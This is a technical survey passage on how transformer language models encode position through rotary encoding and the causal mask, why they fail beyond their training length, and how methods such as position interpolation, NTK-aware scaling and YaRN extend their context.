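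The explanations also differ on what the preferred pair is for. In frequency matching, it should separate near from far as clearly as possible. But the dominant learned pair's average contribution to the scores starts near zero, becomes most negative around the middle of the training length, and returns to near zero at the end. This is the shape of an offset feature. A wave that starts at zero and then falls has ψ = 4.71 radians, just above Jonasson's lower limit of 4.64 for a pair that turns 3 radians over the training length. The learned pair therefore has about the speed that frequency matching predicts and the shape that Jonasson describes. The two explanations may be compatible, since a pair that lowers scores across the whole training length has to turn slowly enough not to raise them again before the end.

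None of these explanations accounts for the pairs slower than the band, which often have long vectors too. Those pairs rotate too little over the training length to distinguish positions well, so the model probably uses them to match content. Score energy doesn't distinguish this use from a positional one, so some of the concentration in Qwen2.5-1.5B may be unrelated to distance. The learned frequencies fit this interpretation, since training reduced the slowest ones almost to zero.

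## Where else does a model store position besides the rotary angles?

RoPE does not rotate values, so a head does not copy a token's angle into the next layer. The causal mask still puts information about position into the hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens between layers. Each token can attend to one more token than the token before it, and this difference affects its vector. A model with RoPE therefore has a second source of positional information, which also changes when the input gets longer.

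### How the causal mask marks position

Suppose a NoPE head gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, and its value is 1 for the start marker and 0 for all other tokens. The head's output at position i is then 1/i, which is 0.1 at position 10 and 0.001 at position 1,000. This identifies early positions precisely, but later ones are hard to tell apart because the outputs at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

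*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) proves that transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE) can recover position. The first layer can write absolute positions into the hidden states, and later layers can turn them into relative ones. For example, if a query at position p contains the numbers (1, −p) and a key at position n contains (n, 1), their dot product is n − p, so the score falls by 1 for every token of distance.

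*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) looked for positional information in trained models. Its NoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors. The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a token's position from its hidden state while the model's own weights stay fixed. The probe did no better than chance at the start of the NoPE model, but by the middle layers it was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. Its predictions became less precise later in the sequence, as the 1/i example suggests. A NoPE model without a causal mask, trained to fill in missing words, failed almost completely, with a perplexity of 147 against about 4 with positional encoding.

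A successful probe shows that position can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), a probe recovered position even from a model with random weights and random inputs. The model was untrained, so it could not have learned to use position.

To test whether the NoPE model uses position information, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model clearly depends on word order, which it can only get through the mask. But the test doesn't show that the model relies on the absolute positions that the probe recovered. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, the attention patterns of trained NoPE models were most like those of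 models with T5's relative encoding and least like those of models with absolute position vectors or RoPE.

### Position in the scores of rotary models

The mask can also make a token favour its neighbours. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove this for a transformer with no learned weights and no positional encoding, even if the input vectors are unrelated to one another. In the first layer, each token has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The layer adds the resulting weighted average to the token's original vector. For two tokens at positions i and j, with j earlier, the dot product of their new vectors is

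2 / (e + i − 1).

This does not depend on j, but the lengths of the vectors do. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector doubles in length, while later tokens' vectors grow less. The next layer normalises all vectors to the same length, which reduces the scores of early tokens most. By this calculation, the tenth token has a score of 0.068 with the first token and 0.106 with the ninth. The ninth token therefore gets only 4% more weight than the first, but the preference became clearer by the third and fourth layers in simulations. It was much stronger in a trained NoPE model because the learned weights amplified it.

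When Kim and colleagues added RoPE to the simulation, the scores no longer depended only on distance. They found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B by averaging scores over 1,000 texts and subtracting the mean score at each distance. The remaining differences were about ±1, compared with about ±10 for the scores themselves, but a difference of 1 still changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of 2.7. The effect mainly involved the first few keys, and the researchers leave open whether it affects performance on long inputs.

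In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position improves a prediction of the score based on distance alone. In 256-token texts, absolute position explained a further 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance on average in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. The figure was 25% to 31% for the first five queries and below 2% beyond the first 25 tokens.

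Removing the mask from the trained models reduced this effect to 9–35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the softmax, whose denominator has more terms at later positions, and the remaining part to the hidden states. This division is doubtful because they measured scores before the softmax. The denominator can affect those scores only through the hidden states from earlier layers. Their figures for Llama also conflict, since the remaining share is 35% overall but between 50% and 70% in every layer.

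Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether heads use the position information that a probe can decode. In Llama 3.2 1B, they removed the direction in the hidden states that best predicted position, which reduced the effect of absolute position on the attention scores by only 3%. Disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. The effect must come mostly from other directions, so a probe can find a clear record of position that has little effect on how heads choose tokens. They did not test whether these effects change the model's answers.

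### Separating position from content

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, extracted position without a probe. They ran a model on 32,000 texts and averaged the hidden states at each position t in each layer l. Content varies between texts and mostly averages out, leaving a positional vector p(l, t). Each hidden state is then the sum of two parts,

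h(l, t) = p(l, t) + c(l, t),

where c is the content of the particular text. They also subtracted the average of p over all positions to get what they call the positional basis, the part that differs from one position to another.

Researchers further trained versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different encodings on sequences of 2,048 tokens, then compared them. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole sequence. In a version with no positional encoding (NoPE) whose heads could attend only to the last 512 tokens, about 512 more positions became distinct with each layer. Positional information therefore seems to spread from the first tokens to later ones.

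To test this, the researchers removed parts of the first few tokens' value vectors. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

| Part removed | TinyLlama, NoPE | TinyLlama, RoPE | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 6.06 | 6.74 |
| Whole value | over 1,000 | 11.98 | 16.27 |
| Positional vector | over 1,000 | 12.28 | 17.20 |
| Positional basis only | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
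| Content | 8.20 | 6.63 | 17.6 |

The NoPE model broke down when it lost the positional part but hardly changed when it lost the content, so it clearly depends on position from the first tokens. The evidence is weaker for the RoPE models. Removing only the positional basis did far more damage than removing the entire value, so the loss of positional information can't explain the damage. It probably comes from the average vector left behind, which every head attending to the first tokens then copies. In Llama 3, removing the content was as harmful as removing the positional vector.

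Dong and colleagues also removed the positional vectors from queries and keys. In the head they show from the small RoPE model, this reduced attention to the first tokens and weakened the decay of attention with distance. Some of the decay in rotary models may therefore come from the hidden states rather than the rotation.

### Positional vectors beyond the training length

On inputs longer than the training length, positional vectors can take values not seen in training. At twice its training length of 8,192 tokens, Llama 3 8B had positional vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to those within the training length, and its perplexity exceeded 1,000. In Yi-9B the similarity was lower, at 0.24, but perplexity rose only to 103. The size of the change in positional vectors is therefore a poor predictor of the rise in perplexity. The rotary angles were also new in both models.

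Methods that extend a model's usable length change these vectors too. Dong and colleagues applied dynamic NTK, which slows the rotations as the input grows, to the small RoPE model. At 4,096 tokens, the model's positional vectors stretched to about twice their original range, so the vector that had been at token 2,048 now appeared near the end of the input. Perplexity stayed at 6.00. At 8,192 tokens, the vectors stretched by a factor of 3.75, slightly less than the fourfold increase in length, and perplexity rose to 6.78.

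A NoPE model has no rotary angles, so the researchers could change its positional vectors alone. In the fourth layer, they replaced these vectors with stretched versions of the ones from within the training length. Perplexity on book text fell from over 1,000 to 15.6 at 4,096 tokens, though it rose from 11.9 to 13.5 at 2,048 tokens. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar positional vectors caused much of the NoPE model's failure. The researchers did not try the replacement in a RoPE model, so it is unclear how much of a RoPE model's failure has the same cause.

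### Single channels that track position

Some of this positional information is concentrated in single coordinates of the hidden state, called channels. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings and looked for channels whose values rose or fell steadily along the sequence. They found such channels in models with RoPE, with other positional encodings and with no positional encoding. One is channel 213 in Mistral 7B.

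This channel's value depends much more on the mask than on the rotation. When the researchers prevented tokens 400 to 600 from attending to earlier ones, the channel changed sharply at those tokens. Subtracting 200 from the positions used to rotate those tokens changed the channel only slightly.

They then tested whether the model uses the channel by having it find one of 50 key-value pairs. Lowering channel 213 by 0.3 in the tokens of the 26th pair, in layers 15 to 20, made the model attend to that pair more than to the first. The same change to the 36th pair increased attention to that pair, even though it was the wrong answer. The channel therefore affects where the model attends, which a probe alone could not have shown.

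Yu and colleagues also tried to improve retrieval by shrinking or reversing one such channel when the last token attends to the rest. With 140 pairs, Gemma 7B's average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.5%, but Llama 2 13B's fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. They chose each channel by testing candidates on 100 examples of the same task. Without this selection step, the method made Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B slightly worse at answering questions. Changing a channel that closely tracks position evidently doesn't always help.

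### Why the middle of the input has less influence

The mask also affects how strongly each part of the input influences the output. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token input gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see. After one layer, each token has contributed equally to the last one. After two layers, the share of token j is

(1/1000) (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/1000).

The first token now has about 7.5 times an equal share of the influence and token 500 about 0.7 times, because early tokens also affect the final position through the tokens in between. The last token has almost no influence through attention, but each layer adds its input to its output, which preserves the last token's own vector. Influence therefore follows a U-shaped curve, highest at the two ends.

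*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives such a curve for networks of any depth and finds it in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. The curve was identical with and without RoPE and persisted in the pretrained models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also includes positional encoding in its calculation and adjusts how much of its input each layer preserves. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its mismatch with measured influence was about 85% smaller than that of simpler calculations.

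These results offer another possible explanation for why models miss information in the middle, besides the one Urrutia and colleagues suggested, which relied on a single rotary pair. But influence doesn't determine accuracy, and models can learn to compensate for an uneven start. Yu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 was already almost perfect on long retrieval tasks.

### When a failure is not due to the angles alone

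If a rotary model fails on a longer input, both its relative angles and its hidden states may be outside their training range. The NoPE version of TinyLlama failed at 4,096 tokens although it had no angles. The NoPE version with a 512-token window also failed, with perplexity rising from 12.9 to 714, even though none of its heads attended over a longer distance than in training.

A narrower window of 80 tokens prevented this failure. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so information can travel at most 1,760 tokens through the windows, which is less than the training length. The positional vectors therefore stop changing before the input exceeds that length. Adding RoPE to the model with the 512-token window also kept its positional vectors and perplexity stable, perhaps because the rotation made the model depend less on positional information from the mask.

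The rotary angles can still hurt performance on long inputs. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* reports that the perplexity of a RoPE model with about a billion parameters rose steeply beyond its training length of 1,024 tokens, while a comparable model with no positional encoding (NoPE) handled almost twice that length.

Dynamic NTK slows the rotations, but it also brought the positional vectors back into a familiar range, so a model's recovery does not prove that the angles were the only problem. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to change the angles while holding the hidden states fixed, or correct the hidden states without changing the angles.

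## What goes wrong inside a model past its training length?

LLaMA 7B, which Meta trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, has a perplexity of 7.2 on books at that length and more than 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report these figures in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* and note that, past its training length, the model loses access to nearby text as well as distant text. For example, it can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900.

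These two positions are only 100 tokens apart, so the angle between them was common in training. Unless the hidden states have gone wrong, the problem must come from other tokens. The query at position 3,000 also has a score with each of the roughly 950 tokens at least 2,048 places back, including the first token, which is the usual attention sink. A high score for any of these tokens takes attention weight away from the nearby evidence.

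### Angles outside the training range

The standard explanation is that partial-cycle pairs reach relative angles that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the number of coordinates that avoid this problem. For a head of width d, a base b and a training length L, it is

d_extra = 2⌈(d/2) log_b(L/2π)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They call this number the critical dimension. It is 92 out of 128 for LLaMA 2. For Llama 3 8B, with a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192 tokens, the same formula gives 70, which leaves 29 pairs that never complete a circle.

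*Beyond Real* offers a more specific explanation. RoPE multiplies products of query and key coordinates by the cosine or sine of the relative angle. In a pair that turns less than a quarter circle during training, neither the cosine nor the sine is ever negative, so the model isn't trained on negative values of either. When the input to LLaMA 2 doubles to 8,192 tokens, this explanation applies to only 10 of the 18 partial-cycle pairs. The sine turns negative for the first time in pairs 50 to 54, and the cosine does in pairs 55 to 59. In pairs 46 to 49, both already took negative values during training, and in pairs 60 to 63, which still turn less than a quarter circle, neither becomes negative.

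Liu and colleagues tested the general explanation by changing only the 36 coordinates beyond the critical dimension in LLaMA 2 7B. They first capped the position number for these coordinates at 4,096, so that all later tokens had the same rotation there. Attention scores on long inputs then varied much less, except in one outlying head, and the model performed better at the extra length. They also tried deleting the 36 coordinates and fine-tuning the model, which then handled more than 20,000 tokens, clearly more than a model fine-tuned with them intact. The first experiment is the better evidence because it leaves the weights and all the other coordinates unchanged.

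They also fine-tuned the model with smaller bases, which make the slow pairs rotate faster, while keeping the sequences at 4,096 tokens. Perplexity on longer inputs improved slightly as the base fell from 10,000 to 8,000, and more quickly once it passed 2,608, 1,304 and 652. At these three values, the slowest pair covers about a quarter, a half and the whole of a circle during training. With a base of 500, the perplexity curve stayed smooth beyond 48,000 tokens. These results fit the explanation well, but they cover only perplexity, which is a weak guide to retrieval.

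The critical dimension is an approximate boundary. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) describes unseen angles as a problem only for slow pairs, but *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* credits it with showing that fast pairs can also drift slowly out of their training range. Liu and colleagues used the critical dimension to predict the longest context a model can handle after fine-tuning with a larger base, and the predictions closely matched the results for their LLaMA 2 models. Li's survey advises against treating these predictions as hard limits for other models. Another survey, *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), describes part of the theory as mistaken but still useful as a guide.

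### From unfamiliar angles to wrong scores

Chen and colleagues argued that an unfamiliar angle could produce an enormous score, although it does not have to produce a harmful one. They treated a head's score over distance as a curve made up of 64 waves, and fitted such curves to random points within the training length of 2,048. The curve they plotted stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but went beyond 8,000 outside it, and almost every set of random points gave a similar result.

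An important weakness of this illustration is that its curves come from unconstrained fitting, not from a trained head. A pair can't contribute more than its amplitude, so a score of 8,000 requires amplitudes that add up to at least 8,000, with contributions that almost cancel at every trained distance. When Chen and colleagues penalised large amplitudes in the fit, scores outside the trained range could be comparable to those inside it. Real amplitudes seem to be much smaller. In the slow pair of Gemma's apostrophe head, ordinary tokens have an amplitude of about 9 after scaling, so rotation can change that pair's contribution by at most about 18.

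Chen and colleagues also compare two bounds. Interpolation places some positions between whole numbers, where the attention score must stay close to a straight line between the scores at the two nearest whole numbers. Their bound on the deviation from that line is about 600 times smaller than a general bound on scores at any distance. The comparison suggests that interpolation is safer, but it compares a limit on an error with a limit on an entire score. It doesn't show how large a real model's scores become.

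A much smaller change can do serious damage, because the softmax exponentiates scores. In Phi-1, for example, the rotary offset feature lowers the scores of distant tokens within the training length of 2,048 tokens, but can strongly raise them beyond it. If the angle between query and key is at the lower limit that Jonasson derived, the pair's contribution rises from about −35 at 2,048 tokens to about +68 at 4,170, where the query points the same way as the key. After division by 8, a token at that distance scores nearly 13 points higher than a nearby one, assuming that the other pairs treat them equally. It therefore gets more than 300,000 times the attention weight.

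The same reversal should happen to the dominant learned pair that Karypis and colleagues found, which has the shape of an offset feature. Its wave has a period of about 2.2 training lengths, so it would turn positive at about 1.1 training lengths and peak at about 1.65. These calculations extrapolate the learned waves past the training length and are not measurements of a model's behavior there. But they show how unfamiliar angles could reverse a head's preferences without extreme scores.

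### Opposed clusters and the sink

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* proposes that the preference for the sink matters most. The researchers compared the directions of queries and keys before and after rotation in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, using Wikipedia text. Before rotation, the keys in a head pointed in similar directions, and so did the queries, with average cosine similarities generally close to 1. Keys and queries mostly pointed away from each other, although their average similarity was only slightly negative.

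In this arrangement, the product of a query and a key is normally negative, so a key can stand out by being at right angles to the query, which gives a product of zero. In the usual picture of attention, unrelated queries and keys have a product near zero and matching ones have a large positive product. The result is the same in both cases, because adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax.

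The first token gets most of the attention by default, because its short key has a dot product close to zero with any query. If the first token scores 0 and 4,000 ordinary tokens score −10 each, the first token gets 85% of the weight. A relevant token with a score of 3 would get about 20 times the first token's weight, so the head can still retrieve information from it.

Rotation over a long input breaks this default by spreading out the two clusters until they begin to overlap, and some unrelated queries and keys align by chance. If just 40 of the 4,000 ordinary tokens in the example rise to a score of 2, the sink's share falls to 0.3%. The head then copies a mixture of irrelevant values when it should add almost nothing.

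The measurements follow this pattern. In all three models, rotation made queries and keys point further apart on average within the training length. Their similarity began to rise only beyond that length, after about 2,000 tokens in OLMo and 8,000 in Llama and Gemma. In Llama 3, the sink's weight varied widely between measurements but showed no decline up to 8,000 tokens. On longer inputs it fell sharply and approached zero, while the largest product between a query and any key rose steadily with length.

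As a control, the researchers calculated the same quantities from the queries and keys before rotation. Without rotation, the sink's weight started lower but stayed roughly constant as the input grew, and the largest product remained stable. So having more tokens to attend to does not by itself explain the fall.

Both sets of measurements come from the same run of an unmodified model, because switching off rotation in every layer would have disrupted the hidden states. The comparison keeps each head's inputs fixed and changes only the rotation, so it partly separates the effect of the angles from that of the hidden states. In Llama 3, rotation seems to be the immediate cause of the sink's decline. However, each head's inputs still come from earlier layers that use rotation, and the comparison does not test whether the decline causes the model's errors.

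### Why the clusters spread

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for the spreading. If all the keys in a head form a matrix X, with one row per token, the square of X's first singular value is the keys' total squared length along the direction where that total is largest. In Llama 3, this direction accounted for more than 75% of the keys' total squared length on average, ranging from about half in some heads to nearly all in others. The keys are therefore nearly copies of one vector with different lengths.

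The proof assumes that they are exactly that. Each key is a fixed vector v of length 1, multiplied by a number that depends on the token. Let αₖ be the length of v in rotary pair k. As the position changes, the key's coordinates in that pair move around a circle, which eventually divides their squared length evenly between two directions. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so over a long enough input their movements are uncorrelated. The largest share in any one direction then falls from 1 to half of the largest αₖ², which gives

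(first singular value after rotation) / (first singular value before) → (1/√2) maxₖ αₖ.

The first singular value falls to about 71% of its original size if v lies entirely in one pair, and to about 9% if v is spread evenly over 64 pairs. Rotation preserves the length of every key, so a decrease along the main direction must be matched by an increase along others. The keys spread from a tight cluster on one side of the origin into a cloud around it. The same argument applies to the queries.

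Real keys satisfy the assumption only approximately, and the researchers leave that case to future work. The proof also requires key lengths to change smoothly along the text, whereas real ones may jump from word to word. Irregular lengths unrelated to position would probably average out too, but the proof does not cover them.

A more important limitation is that the result holds for infinitely long inputs and does not involve the training length. Llama 3's slowest pair needs millions of tokens to complete a full rotation, so even the longest inputs in the study are far from that limit. The theorem explains why the clusters eventually disperse but not why the trouble begins at 8,000 tokens. In the measurements, the first singular value fell gradually up to 4,000 tokens and faster beyond the training length.

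The timing probably comes from what the model learned. Within the training length, rotation helps keep queries and keys apart, just as an offset feature lowers the scores of distant tokens, but nothing in training enforces that separation at greater distances. If so, sink collapse and offset features may be partly the same phenomenon, since both depend on slow pairs that lower scores within the training length and start to raise them beyond it.

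### Selection by distance can survive

Some uses of position carry over to longer inputs. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. The training sequences had 8 to 16 random tokens, and the test sequences had up to 48. With learned position vectors, accuracy fell to about 7% at lengths not seen in training, close to the 5% expected from guessing. With RoPE, accuracy was 83% at 48 tokens when the target was the adjacent token. The RoPE head's attention peaked at the correct distance in every run at every length. A two-layer model with four heads copied perfectly at 48 tokens when the target was three places back.

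The successful head resembles the hand-built previous-token head. Its average query and key differ by roughly the rotation needed for the target distance. The match was close for targets two and three places back, with cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.87, but weaker for the adjacent token, at 0.62. Adding tokens does not change the scores of existing ones, and if all the waves peak at the target, no new distance can score higher on average.

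The head manages this despite many unfamiliar angles. It has a width of 64 and a base of 10,000, so 28 of its 32 pairs have periods longer than 16 tokens. New angles are therefore not harmful in themselves, but they become harmful when the scores they produce can exceed those the head relies on.

The target still loses attention weight as the number of tokens grows. Singh and colleagues show that its weight in a sequence of L tokens is

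a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r),

where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. For a target three places back, a slightly more flexible curve of this kind gives a weight of 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48. Extending that curve to 1,000 tokens would leave the target with only 9%. Singh and colleagues suggest that large rotary models degrade through such dilution. It could well contribute, but a gradual decline does not fit LLaMA's jump in perplexity from 7.2 to more than 1,000 at twice its training length.

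They also trained a head without the softmax, and it reached 96% accuracy at the training lengths but only 7% at 48 tokens. It had learned a combination of waves that fitted the trained distances but had no reliable peak beyond them. Chen and colleagues' fitted curves fail in the same way. Training with a softmax seems to discourage this kind of solution, at least in this simple task.

Copying a whole passage is harder because the distance between each token and its copy depends on the passage's length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a multi-layer RoPE model that relied partly on a positional pattern to find the next token to copy. This pattern broke up once the copied position exceeded the training range. The model also matched tokens by their context, but this became ambiguous when the text repeated itself. Exact transfer to longer inputs therefore seems to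 depend on the required distance staying the same.

### Does losing the sink cause the failure?

Removing a sink can break a model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes experiments by Xiao and colleagues in which a model kept only the most recent tokens in memory. When the first few tokens dropped out, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of them returned it to its earlier level. These tokens carried almost no meaning, so the model apparently needed them as a place to put unused attention.

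*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports a more controlled test in a toy model, where some queries required attention to add nothing to the token. Those queries gave 99% of their weight to the sink, while other queries gave it 1%. Removing the sink and redistributing its weight raised the model's error to 0.144 and mainly harmed the queries that needed attention to add nothing. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at only 0.019, so the sink helped by absorbing weight rather than by supplying information. This supports the mechanism in *Frayed RoPE*, but the test did not involve long inputs.

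A model does not need a sink to process long inputs, however. In the model Qiu and colleagues measured, a gate that let heads output almost nothing cut the first token's share of attention by about 90%, to 4.8%. After context extension, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 for the ungated one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks also largely disappear when the training loss covers only positions far into a sequence. Sink collapse could still cause failure in models that have learned to depend on a sink, but these results make it unlikely that a low sink weight is harmful in every model.

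The geometry may also differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2, which has no rotary encoding, to an interaction between a learned query bias, the first layer's processing of position vectors, and the key weights. Disrupting any one of these weakened, moved or removed the sink. The three rotary models examined all had the short key and opposed clusters, but a sink can also form in other ways.

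Problems other than unseen angles can also disturb attention on long inputs. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists a separate failure in which attention spreads over more tokens. Dong and colleagues found that unfamiliar positional vectors can make attention collapse, even in models without rotation. In Llama 3, the sink's weight stayed stable in the unrotated control, so neither problem is likely to be the main reason for the sink's decline, but both could still harm heads that retrieve content.

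The evidence that rotation weakens the sink is therefore stronger than the evidence that the weakened sink causes the failure. *Frayed RoPE* reports that models trained with an encoding designed to keep the clusters apart coped better with longer inputs, but that encoding changed much more than the sink. A more direct test would be to restore the sink's weight in an existing model on a long input, keep the other tokens' weights the same relative to one another, and measure whether the answers recover.

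## Why does stretching positions let a model read further?

If a model fails on long inputs because its slow pairs reach unfamiliar angles, one remedy is to make the pairs rotate more slowly. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did this to every pair in the LLaMA models, and a developer known as kaiokendev independently published the same idea. To extend a model from its training length L to a new length αL, position interpolation divides each token's position by α. This is the same as dividing every frequency by α:

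ω′ⱼ = ωⱼ / α.

With α = 4, a token at position 8,000 gets the rotation that position 2,000 had in training, so no pair of dimensions rotates further than it did then.

Without any further training, this change cut LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books at 8,192 tokens from more than 1,000 to 16.1. At 16,384 tokens, perplexity was 112. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, it was 7.12 at 8,192 tokens and 7.05 at 16,384, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048.

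Fine-tuning worked much worse without interpolation. Chen and colleagues hid a passkey at increasing distances and recorded how far back a model could find it at least 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps on 8,192-token inputs, the uninterpolated 7B model reached only 2,560 tokens. Interpolated models reached their full target length after 200 steps, even when the target was 32,768 tokens.

### What stretching does to a previous-token head

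Interpolation also changes heads that were working well. If S(m) is a head's score at distance m for a given query and key, slowing every pair by α changes it to

S′(m) = Σⱼ Aⱼ cos((ωⱼ/α)m + φⱼ) = S(m/α).

A previous-token head's attention peaks at m = 1. With α = 4 and unchanged weights, the peak moves to m = 4, so the head attends to the wrong token.

The table shows the size of the effect for the three-pair head built earlier, which has frequencies of 1, 0.866 and 0.75 radians per token. Each score is given as a share of the maximum.

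| Distance m | Original | Interpolated by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −0.82 | 1 |

Suppose the amplitudes originally give the previous token 100 times the weight of the current one. Among the nine nearest tokens, the previous token then has 94% of the weight. After interpolation it has 2%, and the token four places back has 31%.

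Fine-tuning can move the peak back to the right distance by changing the phases. In the fastest pair, for example, the key should now point 0.25 radians ahead of the query instead of 1 radian. Restoring the original precision is much harder because the peak remains four times as wide. To separate the previous token from its neighbours as clearly as before, the head needs amplitudes about 15 times as large, so both its queries and its keys must be almost four times as long.

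Wu and colleagues observed the same movement in a small trained model. Each training sequence had eight item-label pairs followed by a query item, whose label always matched the one in the fifth pair. The model could solve this by attending either to the middle of the list or to a fixed distance from the end. When they doubled the list to 16 pairs, the model still attended at the same distance from the end, so it had learned to use distance. Interpolation by 2 moved its attention towards the middle of the longer list. That would help if the middle pair were still the right one, but hurt if the right pair were still at the old distance.

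### Slowing only the pairs that need it

A fast pair has been through every angle in training, so interpolation does little for it and mainly misplaces its peaks. Later methods therefore slow the fast pairs less. The first of these, NTK-aware scaling, appeared on Reddit in 2023 and takes its name from neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks have trouble learning fine detail from inputs without high-frequency components. It raises the base instead of dividing the positions:

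b′ = b α^(d/(d−2)), so that ω′ⱼ = ωⱼ α^(−2j/(d−2)).

The fastest pair has an exponent of 0 and keeps its speed, while the slowest has an exponent of −1 and slows by a factor of α. For a head of width 128 and α = 4, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900.

The pairs in between slow by less than α, so some still reach angles that didn't occur in training. In LLaMA 2, for example, pair 55 turns 1.50 radians over the training length of 4,096 tokens, but 1.78 radians over 16,384 tokens with the new base. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) notes that users therefore have to set α higher than the extension they want. It lists Code Llama, which used this method, with a factor of 88.6 for an effective context of about 100,000 tokens, only roughly 24 times LLaMA 2's training length.

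Their own method treats pairs according to how many circles each completes in training, r = Lωⱼ/2π. Pairs that complete less than one circle slow by the full factor, and pairs that complete more than 32 keep their speed. For the rest, the new frequency is a weighted average:

ω′ⱼ = γωⱼ + (1 − γ)ωⱼ/α, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

Peng and colleagues chose the thresholds 1 and 32 by experimenting on LLaMA models, and they recommend tuning them for other models. The table shows how much each method slows different pairs when it extends LLaMA 2's context from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

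| Pair j | Circles in training | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 24 | 21 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 46 | 0.87 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scaling by parts leaves pairs 0 to 20 unchanged, including all three in the worked example, so the head in that example would still select the previous token.

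YaRN combines scaling by parts with a softmax temperature. It multiplies every query and every key by 1 + 0.1 ln α. As *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) points out, applying the factor to both sides squares its effect, so the scores grow by

(1 + 0.1 ln α)².

This is 1.30 for α = 4 and 1.63 for α = 16. Larger differences between scores make the attention weights more concentrated.

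One explanation is that sharpening attention counteracts its dilution over more tokens. With four times as many competing tokens, a target's score must rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, to keep the same weight. Multiplying the scores by 1.30 does this for a target that led the others by 4.7. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) gives a related explanation based on entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. Scaling up the scores lowers entropy, but this correction would be needed only in the model's first two layers, the only ones where entropy rose steadily with length.

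Peng and colleagues' measurements also suggest that dilution isn't the whole explanation. They extended LLaMA 7B's context eightfold and compared temperatures on 896 documents of 16,384 tokens, divided into segments of 2,048. The best temperature was about the same in every segment, including the first, where a token has no more tokens to attend to than in training. Slowing the pairs shrinks the differences between nearby distances, as in the worked example, and the temperature may partly compensate for this.

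LongRoPE, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces these rules with a search. Each pair has its own factor,

ω′ⱼ = ωⱼ / λⱼ,

and an evolutionary search finds the factors by repeatedly varying sets of candidates and keeping the best. The earlier rules are special cases. In position interpolation, for example, every λⱼ equals α. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, LongRoPE extended the context beyond 2 million tokens, but it needed several stages of fine-tuning on long inputs.

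### Which pairs cause the failure?

In at least one kind of model, slowing the rotation of a single pair is nearly enough to let the model read further. Karypis and colleagues extended the context of their 2.5-billion-parameter model, which uses learned frequencies. Its dominant pair lowers attention scores throughout the training length of 2,048 tokens but raises them beyond it. Without any scaling, the model failed more sharply than one with standard RoPE.

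Slowing only the dominant pair kept perplexity from rising rapidly and worked about as well as scaling by parts. At positions between 2,048 and 4,095, perplexity was 8.97 with this one change and 8.78 with full YaRN. Most of the failure in this model therefore came from one wave changing sign, at least up to twice the training length. Models with fixed frequencies have no such dominant pair, so their damage is probably spread over several pairs.

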